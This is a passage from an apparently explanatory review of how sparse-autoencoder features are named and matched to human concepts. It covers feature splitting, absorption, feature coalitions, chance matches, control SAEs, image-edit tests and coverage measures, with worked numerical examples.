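Without these conditions, all 6,144 features in each dictionary would have received names. In the Matryoshka SAE, only 2.3% have a name that passes every test. With a larger dictionary of 24,576 features, the number fell to 121, or 0.5%.

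The tests are strict enough to reject many good names along with the bad ones, so the other 98% or 99% of names are not necessarily false. For example, the vocabulary includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A feature that responds perfectly to blue would be almost equally close to all three, so it would fail the second test even though each word is correct. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that such near-synonyms, along with many words that have little meaning of their own, prevent firm conclusions about how many concepts the SAEs have learned.

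The threshold of 0.42 is also specific to their procedure. Their SAEs subtract a constant vector from each embedding before encoding it. When the team subtracted the same vector from the word embeddings, as the original method prescribes, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2. When they skipped this subtraction, correct matches scored above 0.42. The feature closest to each word was the same either way for over 95% of the concepts. A similarity of 0.2 can therefore indicate a good match under one procedure and a bad one under another, so anyone who borrows the threshold has to copy the procedure too.

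Even a correct name is unlikely to score close to 1. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy largely separate regions, despite training meant to align them. Zaigrajew and colleagues' feature for "smile" has a similarity of 0.59 to the word, although the images and captions that activate it most strongly clearly show or mention smiling. According to the same paper on CLIP's text encoders, small changes of wording can shift a text embedding enough to change a result even when the meaning stays the same, so the choice between "dog" and "a dog" could affect which name a feature gets. The search tool in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses three phrasings of each concept, including "an image of a close up of" followed by the word.

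### How often the names are right

The number of names that pass a threshold isn't an accuracy rate, because it doesn't show how many of them people would judge correct. Zaigrajew and colleagues inspected the top words by hand, but they counted the names that met the numerical conditions. The most direct evidence comes from three small tests by Rao and colleagues.

One test of the names was a survey. The team ranked the features of their SAE by the similarity between each decoder vector and its name, then drew five features at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For each feature, 22 people saw twelve of the images that activated it most and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. Names tended to be more accurate where the similarity was higher. In the bottom group, some features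 had no recognisable concept, so no name could have been right. Others had a clear concept but a poor name, which the team thinks may be due to gaps in the vocabulary. The result supports using a similarity threshold, but fifteen features are too few to estimate an error rate for all 8,192. The raters also saw only images that activated each feature strongly, and a feature whose name fits those images may also fire weakly on many other things.

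Another test used the names to edit a classifier. The team trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds in pictures where land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. It used five features for each class, which the team sorted by name alone into birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull", "ducks") and other things ("forest", "beach", "canoeing", "landing", "clic"). Removing the features named for other things raised accuracy from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds in front of water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds in front of land. Removing the bird features instead cut overall accuracy from 82.8% to 60.8%.

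This is good evidence that the names separated birds from backgrounds, which is a fairly coarse distinction. The "gull" feature would have passed the test just as easily if it responded to seabirds in general. The nearest-word rule also produced "clic", a name that is hard to interpret even though the classifier relied on the feature.

The remaining test used images from the SUN Attribute dataset, which people have labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as their vocabulary, dropped features that were too far from their names and merged those that shared a name. They then compared the attributes that the named features indicated for each image with the attributes that people had marked. The average intersection over union was 18.3%, slightly worse than the 22.0% they got by skipping the SAE and comparing each image directly with the attribute words in CLIP. The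 score doesn't show how many names were wrong, because a correctly named feature that misses many cases also lowers it. Calculating precision and recall for each named feature on the same images could separate the two problems.

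## What if a concept and a feature do not pair one to one?

Scoring single features against single concepts works best when each concept has its own feature, which is often not the case in SAEs. Several features may share one concept, a general feature may miss cases that more specific features cover, and one feature may respond only to a combination of concepts. In these cases, a search for the best single match will miss concepts that the SAE represents, or give features names that fit badly.

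### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several more specific features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Bricken and colleagues. They found one feature in a small dictionary for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three features instead, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats each feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. In those terms, splitting means the broad feature's set is roughly the union of narrower sets that hardly overlap.

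Splitting can lower F1 sharply. Suppose a concept divides into *n* equal parts, and each part has a feature that never fires on anything else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/*n*, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

If a concept splits evenly across two features, each feature scores 0.67. With three, each scores exactly 0.5 and fails a rule that requires more than 0.5, even though the three together cover the concept perfectly.

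In absorption, a general feature doesn't fire on some tokens it should cover because a more specific feature fires there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature that detects tokens starting with "S" with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", where a feature for variants of that word fires instead.

The "short" feature also carries the information about the first letter. The team found the direction that encodes "starts with S" by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one concept from a model's activations. The "short" feature's decoder vector is only about a fifth as well aligned with this direction as the general feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount along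 that direction. Switching off the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because of the sparsity penalty. Since "short" always starts with "S", an SAE without absorption would activate both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature. If the "short" feature also supplies the "S" direction, the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 25% of inputs had a general property and 5% had a specific one, which never appeared without the general one. The SAE's general feature fired only when the specific property was absent, so it missed a fifth of its cases, for a recall of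 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

A feature with a gap like this easily passes a threshold of 0.5, and the name "starts with S" doesn't show that the feature misses some words. The team found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and varying the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't remove it.

Composition merges concepts that occur together into one feature. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features could represent them all, but each coloured shape would need two active features. With nine features, one for each combination, each coloured shape needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. If all combinations are equally common, the "blue square" feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 for "blue", and the same for "square". Its F1 score is therefore 0.5 for each concept, and either name omits one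 of the two concepts the feature requires.

Real features also seem to be composed of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first one, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". They also found that larger dictionaries contain some new information along with finer or merged versions of features in smaller ones. They conclude that enlarging an SAE is unlikely, on its own, to produce a definitive list of concepts, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

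### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz and colleagues match each concept to a small group of features, which they call a coalition. The simplest way to form one would be to take the features with the highest individual scores, but these often fire on the same images. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, chooses each new feature for what the earlier ones missed:

1. Start with an empty coalition and a list of all the images that show the concept. These are the uncovered images.
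2. Score every feature against the uncovered images, using F1 or its weighted version, and pick the best.
3. Remove the images on which that feature fires from the uncovered list.
4. Join the feature to the coalition by logical OR, so that the coalition is on whenever at least one member is on.
5. Compute the coalition's F1 against all the images that show the concept. If it has not risen, drop the new feature and stop. Otherwise keep it and return to step 2, up to a maximum coalition size.

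Suppose a concept is present in images 1 to 10 of a collection, and three features fire as follows.

| Feature or coalition | Fires on | Correct | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6, 11 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| B | 6–9, 12 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| C | 1–5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| A or C | 1–6, 11 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| A or B | 1–9, 11, 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| B or C | 1–9, 12 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

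A and C have the best individual scores, but C fires only where A already does, so adding it to A changes nothing. The greedy method also starts with A, which leaves images 7 to 10 uncovered. On these four images, C scores zero, while B fires on three and scores 0.67. The method therefore adds B, which raises the coalition's F1 to 0.86. The search then stops because no feature fires on image 10, so adding more features can't help.

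The method discourages overlap by counting B's firing on image 6 as a false alarm in the second round. The image shows the concept, but A has already covered it.

The method never reverses a choice, so it can miss the best coalition. In this example, B and C together would have scored 0.90. Giving precision more weight in step 2 leads the method to that pair. With β = 0.5, C scores 0.83 and A scores 0.79, so the method picks C first and then adds B. In tests on bird attributes, Klotz and colleagues found that a lower β needed larger coalitions to reach a given F1 but usually ended with a higher F1. They recommend β = 0.5 as a compromise.

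The worked results above join the features by OR, as the paper's algorithm does. One formula in the paper appears to use AND instead. The choice matters because under AND, A and B would be on together only for image 6, which would give an F1 of 0.18.

OR works well when the features are narrower than the concept. It can reassemble a split concept, cover cases that a feature misses because of absorption, or recover "blue" from features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. But it can't build a narrow concept out of broad features. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with "striped belly", which an SAE might divide between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Combining these with OR would match birds with stripes anywhere and birds with any visible belly. AND would match only birds for which both features fire, but that would still include a bird with a plain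 belly and striped wings.

### Coalitions on birds and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on two annotated concept sets. One contains 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, from the photograph collection CUB. The other contains 80 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on image embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without text.

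They compared four types of SAE:

- TopK again has a limit of 32 active features for each image.
- BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch, so some images can use more features than others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka, in the version used here, trains nested dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the design: the first few features must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary.

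A larger dictionary gives more chances of a lucky match, so the team ran the same matching on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracted its average F1 from the trained SAE's. Suppose the trained SAE's score rises from 0.40 to 0.46 as the dictionary grows, while the untrained one's rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The adjusted score falls from 0.30 to 0.26, so the apparent improvement came from having more candidates. In the experiments, the untrained scores did rise steadily with dictionary size for both image collections and both models. But the subtraction only corrects an average over all concepts and doesn't identify which individual matches are due to luck.

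The adjustment also makes the comparison between coalitions and single features fairer. When F1 guides the selection, a coalition can't score below the best single feature on the images used for matching, because it starts with that feature and grows only if F1 rises. The untrained SAE's features can form coalitions in the same way, so subtracting its score removes much of this advantage. Klotz and colleagues still found that coalitions of up to three features beat single features for every type of SAE, on both collections and with both models. They don't mention scoring the coalitions on held-out images, which would have been a stricter test.

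Choosing complementary features also worked much better than taking the best individual ones. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, the ten best individual features had an adjusted score of 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 and 0.16 with one of 2,048. The greedy method, allowed up to ten features, scored 0.34 and 0.40. Part of this difference arises because the greedy method could stop early, while the simpler method had to use all ten features even when they lowered the score.

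When the team allowed coalitions of up to 20 features for each bird attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. The team suggests that the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. They recommend a limit of three features because scores changed little beyond that.

The best dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. For bird attributes in CLIP, BatchTopK did best with 512 features, Matryoshka with 256 and TopK with 2,048, while JumpReLU's coalition scores were still rising at 4,096. On COCO, the scores for BatchTopK and Matryoshka did not decline at larger sizes. Their early peaks on birds may be due to limited training data, because those SAEs also reconstructed unseen bird images less well as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. When the team edited single attributes or objects in images, larger dictionaries often responded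 less reliably even though they matched better, so a good matching score isn't enough to choose a size.

For CLIP, every SAE scored well below supervised probes trained on the image embeddings, with one probe per concept. The embeddings therefore contain information about the concepts that small groups of features don't recover. The probes' success doesn't prove that the image model has a distinct internal unit for each concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because it shows only that a property can be read from the activations.

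### Naming a feature that belongs to several coalitions

A coalition shows which features a concept needs but doesn't name each one. The search runs separately for every concept, so the same feature can belong to several coalitions. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a feature for yellow that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share.

Suppose a feature fires on 100 images, of which 40 show a yellow head, 40 a yellow crown and 40 a yellow throat, and 95 show at least one of the three. Its precision is 0.40 for each attribute but 0.95 for the three combined. None of the three would be a good name for the feature, and "yellow" is better. Scoring the feature against the combined attribute is a simple way to test the broader name. If the concept set lists colours only by body part, someone has to add the broader concept.

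A similar problem can affect a whole coalition. Three of the four images that most strongly activated the coalition for "orange upperparts" did not have that label. The birds in them were orange underneath, so the coalition seems to respond to orange plumage in general.

When a feature belongs to coalitions for both a broad concept and a narrower one within it, the narrower name is usually better. For example, the "short" feature belongs in a coalition for "starts with S" because it fills a gap there, but it covers only a tiny part of that concept and nearly all of "short". Its label could be "short", with a separate note that it helps cover "starts with S".

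Sometimes a feature's coalitions have nothing obvious in common. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, or some coalitions may include it because it happened to cover a few leftover images. Its precision for each concept can help distinguish these cases. If its precision is low for every concept, leaving the feature unnamed is safer than giving it the name of the first coalition that included it.

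### Concept hierarchies

Nested names like these suggest that features might form a hierarchy, with general features firing alongside more specific ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a structure in six types of SAE trained on image representations. For most of these types, they linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was.

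The hierarchies were mostly shallow. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings, about 2,100 features, roughly a third of the dictionary, were in the hierarchy, but only about 80 were on the third level or deeper. The exception was the Matryoshka design of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionaries. About 1,150 of the 3,340 features in its hierarchy were on the third level or deeper. A concept set with many levels, such as animal, bird, chicken and rooster, would therefore be finer-grained than the hierarchies in most of these SAEs.

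Some of the groups made sense, and others reflected the image model's training. A general "birds" feature had children for various kinds of bird, but also one for angels, probably because of their wings. A "pool" feature had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These images look little alike, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on text, where the same word is used for all of them. A word list could provide the correct name for this feature, but in an annotated set with separate entries for swimming pools and billiard tables, the feature would only partly match each entry.

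The team also found a softer form of absorption. When a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general one often weakened as the specific one strengthened. This doesn't affect a match that counts any activation above zero. With a higher threshold, however, the general feature could count as off on the images where the specific concept is clearest, which would lower recall.

Imposing a hierarchy during training didn't solve the problem. In one SAE with a built-in hierarchy, general and specific features reliably fired together, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated, and the features meant to be specific were often no more specific than their parents. These judgments come from automatic measures, with a few examples inspected by hand, so they don't show how often people would agree with the links between features.

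### Concepts that vary continuously

Years, temperatures and colours vary along a scale or around a circle, and a model may represent them in the same way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the different values of such concepts along curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, in its activations. The curve for days of the week is a loop. Moving an activation along a curve changed the model's output smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses these curves.

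An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. A small, fixed group of features can describe the whole curve, with their strengths giving the position along it, much as two coordinates describe a point on a circle. The team calls this capture. Each feature can instead cover a different stretch, which the team calls tiling. In a mixed form called dilution, many overlapping features cover the curve redundantly.

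Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and measured how well increasing numbers of features could reconstruct each curve. The reconstructions kept improving well past the number of features needed for capture, so these SAEs were diluting the concepts. In the case of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

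Such features match ordinary concepts badly. An idealised feature that fires on every year ending in 7 between 1900 and 1999 has precision 1 but recall 0.1 for the concept "year", so its F1 is 0.18. Three such features joined by OR score 0.46, and reaching 1 takes all ten digits. For the concept "1987", the digit feature and a feature for the 1980s each score 0.18. Joining them by OR lowers the score to 0.10, because the pair fires on 19 different years. Joining them by AND gives exactly 1987. A method that uses only OR would reject the second feature and never find the AND combination.

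Bhalla and colleagues recommend interpreting such features as groups. To find the groups without labelled examples, they fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to the pattern of active and inactive features:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The term *h*<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall, and *J*<sub>ij</sub> measures the relationship between features *i* and *j* after accounting for the other features. *J*<sub>ij</sub> is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that tile a curve exclude each other, so strongly negative values can indicate a group as well as strongly positive ones.

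In a comparison on colours, days and temperatures, this measure and a simpler one based on how often features fire together separated the groups most clearly. Similarity between decoder vectors separated them less clearly, which suggests that searching for neighbours of a named feature could miss the rest of its group. This small comparison used only three features for each concept. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group the team had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team regards the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

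A group of features about temperature could share one curated label, and each feature's own label could give the range it covers. This would require examples annotated with the actual temperature, because annotations that mark only whether a passage mentions temperature can't distinguish a feature for freezing weather from one for heat.

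## How can a real match be told from a chance one?

Naming a feature involves a search, and a search through enough candidates will turn up good scores by luck. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 passages, and each feature fires on 10 passages chosen at random. The average feature has an F1 of 0.01 for the concept. The best feature scores higher, and its score grows with the number of features:

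| Random features searched | Most likely F1 of the best one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 |

None of these would pass an F1 threshold of 0.5, but chance matches are more likely to pass it when the concept is rarer. If a concept appears in only 3 passages and a feature fires on 3, the feature needs to fire on just two of the concept's passages to have an F1 of 0.67. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 55,000, but a search over 10,000 features and 400 such concepts covers four million pairs and would produce about 72 false matches. Requiring a minimum number of examples per concept, as Simon and Zou do, prevents most of them.

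The other protection against chance matches is to test the features on held-out examples. On 1,000 new passages, each of the 72 features again has a 1 in 55,000 chance of passing, so probably none would pass twice.

Statisticians have also developed ways to estimate how many selected candidates are false. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one of them, called knockoffs, to a small language model. For each feature, the method creates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but is constructed without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the real and fake features together. If β<sub>j</sub> is the weight of real feature *j* and β̃<sub>j</sub> is the weight of its fake, the feature's score is

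$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

When a feature has nothing to do with the label, its fake is as likely as the feature itself to get the larger weight, so the number of strongly negative scores is an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 129 features passed a threshold meant to keep false selections to 10% on average.

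The 10% figure depends on the fakes being realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which only roughly fits feature activations because many activations are exactly zero. The other 383 features aren't necessarily noise, since this kind of classifier tends to give little weight to a feature that duplicates another. Passing shows that a feature helps to predict sentiment, but "positive review" may still be a poor name for it.

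Held-out examples and knockoffs both address luck in the sample. Neither detects a match that is stable but has little to do with what the SAE learned, so a control is needed as well. For example, the image model gives photographs of giraffes similar embeddings, so even a feature with a random direction that fires on one giraffe will tend to fire on others. Its match with "giraffe" would therefore hold up on new photographs.

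### Control SAEs

A control SAE goes through the same matching as the real one but lacks something that comes from training. Each kind of control tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | What it shares with the real SAE | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | Number of features | Luck in a large search |
| Untrained SAE on the trained model | Number of features, the model's activations | Groups in the activations that random directions also pick up |
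| SAE trained on a scrambled or untrained model | Number of features, the input data, SAE training | Patterns in the input that survive even a random network |
| SAE with some weights frozen at random values | Number of features, the model's activations, the rest of SAE training | Success that doesn't depend on learning the frozen weights |

Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model is a control of the third kind. Klotz and colleagues used the first two kinds to test the measures themselves. They reasoned that a measure of how well an SAE captures human concepts should be lower for an untrained SAE or random activations. They compared trained SAEs of all types and sizes with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations, using CLIP embeddings of birds and everyday objects.

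Their matching scores fell clearly under both controls, for single features and for coalitions. Their score for responses to edited images fell almost to zero. Three measures from earlier work were less reliable:

- The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. It changed little under either control.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score trains a predictor to relate features to labelled attributes. It separated trained SAEs from the controls on everyday objects but not on birds.
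- CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the original embedding space stay close together in the sparse code. It fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Random projections tend to preserve distances, which makes the CKNNA result less surprising. Klotz and colleagues rated whole SAEs by averaging the two monosemanticity scores over features, though the scores were not designed for that. The averages are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned concepts, but the scores may still be useful for individual features.

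Looking at the images that activate a feature isn't a reliable check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared such images for features from trained and random SAEs in four layers of a CLIP model. Some trained features had clearer concepts than the random ones, but in two of the layers many were ambiguous.

These comparisons concern whole SAEs. To check a single label, such as "duck", one could search for the best "duck" feature in each of 100 untrained SAEs of the same size. If the trained SAE's feature scores higher than all 100, random directions are an unlikely explanation for its score. This check takes little compute because the control SAEs need no training.

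### Random models and frozen weights

SAEs can produce features that look surprisingly good even when trained on language models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. As a control, it also fed the trained models noise in place of token embeddings, so that the same word had a different input vector each time it appeared.

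The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated it. The team scored these judgments by AUROC. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained models was larger for the smallest models.

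The features found in randomised models differed from those in trained models. One feature in a randomised model fires on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", and another fires on "tasks". Random weights still give each occurrence of a token similar activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for that token. The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there become more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way.

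A concept set of single words would therefore match many features in a network that had learned nothing, just as amino acid types did in the shuffled protein model. A concept that people can express in many different words, such as economic growth, is a more informative test.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and froze part of the SAE, an approach that researchers have also tried on embeddings of satellite images. They used three controls:

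- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder vectors stay at random values, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder vectors stay random, while the firing thresholds and decoder vectors are learned.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

They trained these on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token. One of their tests, sparse probing, closely resembles concept matching. For each labelled concept, such as a text's language or topic, it selects the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. A classifier then predicts from that feature alone whether the concept is present, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

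The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE | Explained variance, layer 12 | Probing accuracy, layer 12 | Probing accuracy, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
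| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

In layer 12, the best feature from the frozen-decoder SAE is nearly as accurate as the best one from the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that among tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. With a frozen encoder, the chance correlation comes from the feature directions, so testing on held-out text wouldn't reveal it.

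The encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen, so a feature could come to fire on French text, and "French" would then be a correct label. The frozen-decoder control casts doubt on the further claim that a well-matched feature's decoder vector is a direction the model uses.

The paper's abstract says that the controls match trained SAEs, but this relies on taking the best control for each measure. Across the two models and three layers tested, trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons with a control and did significantly better at single-feature probing in 21. The decoder vectors of a soft-frozen SAE can also learn a good deal about a concept. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it, whereas the closest of 73,728 random vectors to any given direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional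 space would have a cosine of only about 0.09. The soft-frozen SAE's success is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than the success of a fully frozen one.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a match is real either. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the frequent ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

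### Changing the input

A match can beat every control even when the feature responds to something that often accompanies the concept, not to the concept itself. In a TopK SAE that Klotz and colleagues trained on everyday scenes, the four strongest examples for the best "sports ball" feature were all tennis images, and one of them showed no ball. The feature probably responds to tennis in general. Like the open-water feature mistaken for a duck feature, it could pass a held-out test, but it might still fire on a picture after the ball was removed.

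To test for this, Klotz and colleagues built two collections of image pairs with an image-editing model. In synCUB, which has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes, the edit changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted. In synCOCO, the edit removes one kind of object from an everyday scene. The team didn't add objects because many additions would look unnatural, such as a car where a table had been. People checked every synCOCO pair and kept 2,534, covering 79 kinds of object. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck of 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so some faulty edits probably remain.

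The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to the edit in the right direction. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if feature *i* fires on the original image and 0 if it doesn't, and let *ẑ*<sub>i</sub> be the same for the edited image. *I*<sub>add</sub> is the set of features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and *I*<sub>rem</sub> is the set matched to the one it removes. For each pair,

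$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i$$

$$\delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i$$

The maximum is 1 if any feature in the set fires, so each δ is 1 if the set switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. With Δ for the average over all pairs, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

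Suppose 100 edits turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" features switch on in 50 of them and off in 5, so Δ<sub>add</sub> is 0.45. The "solid" features switch off in 40 and on in 10, so Δ<sub>rem</sub> is −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.75 out of 2. For synCOCO, where the edits add nothing, Δ<sub>add</sub> is set to zero, so the highest possible score is 1. A feature that always fires scores zero, and one that switches at random scores about zero because its changes cancel out.

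These scores are the basis for the earlier finding that larger dictionaries often respond less reliably. For TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, matching was best with a dictionary of 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the matching score and the TAPAScore followed similar trends.

On everyday scenes, the matching score and the TAPAScore both rose at first with dictionary size. Beyond roughly 1,000 features, the TAPAScore fell for three of the four SAE types, although matching held steady or improved. Matryoshka's TAPAScore kept rising until 2,048 features but was lower overall. Across all the SAEs for these scenes, the TAPAScore had almost no correlation with the coalition matching scores and a negative correlation with the single-feature scores. The declines at large dictionary sizes were milder with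 DINOv2 embeddings.

Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderate dictionary sizes and reporting both scores. They don't establish why large dictionaries respond less well. The search may have more features to choose from that track backgrounds or other things that appear with a concept, or narrow features learned from real photographs may not respond to edited ones.

The team also checked whether features matched to other attributes stayed the same. On average, the set of features for an untouched attribute changed state in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on everyday scenes. The rate on birds is substantial for an edit meant to affect one attribute, though the team considers these rates low. Some of the changes may be legitimate, since the features for a spotted breast and a spotted belly could overlap.

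Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. Reasoning texts often contain phrases such as "wait" and "let's", so a feature that detects one of these phrases would also be more active on reasoning, even in held-out texts. The team took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of the increases were small.

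The team then tested 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. A language model guessed what each feature detected, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning that had activated it. None of the 248 met the team's standard for a reasoning feature. That standard is strict, and the search could stop after finding three non-reasoning texts that activated a feature and three paraphrases that did not, so the result shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. The features may still carry some information about reasoning, but "reasoning" is too broad a label for them.

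### Changing the feature

Editing an image or a text tests what a feature detects. To test how the model uses the feature, researchers change the feature itself, as in the earlier example of the Arabic script feature.

Korznikov and colleagues did this for their trained and frozen SAEs with a test called RAVEL. They encoded the word "Paris" with an SAE and replaced some of its feature values with those for "Tokyo", using a procedure that learned which values to swap. They then decoded the result and let the model continue. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

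In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72, the soft-frozen SAE 0.73 and the frozen-decoder SAE about 0.56. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part of the test completely and fully pass the second. The frozen-decoder SAE improved on that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did, though the researchers treat its score as competitive. In layer 19, the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so its features gave almost no selective control over the model's answers on this test, even though single features from that layer recognised concepts with 81% accuracy.

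## How much of an SAE can a concept set name?

Even if every match is real, a concept set can leave most of an SAE's features unnamed, and many concepts in the set can have no matching feature. Feature coverage is the share of features that match at least one concept in the set. Concept coverage is the share of concepts that match at least one feature.

One can be high while the other is low. Suppose someone matches an SAE's 1,000 features first with a list of ten common animals and then with the title of every entry in an encyclopedia.

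| Concept set | Concepts | Concepts with a match | Concept coverage | Features with a match | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common animals | 10 | 9 | 90% | 20 | 2% |
| Encyclopedia titles | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 800 | 80% |

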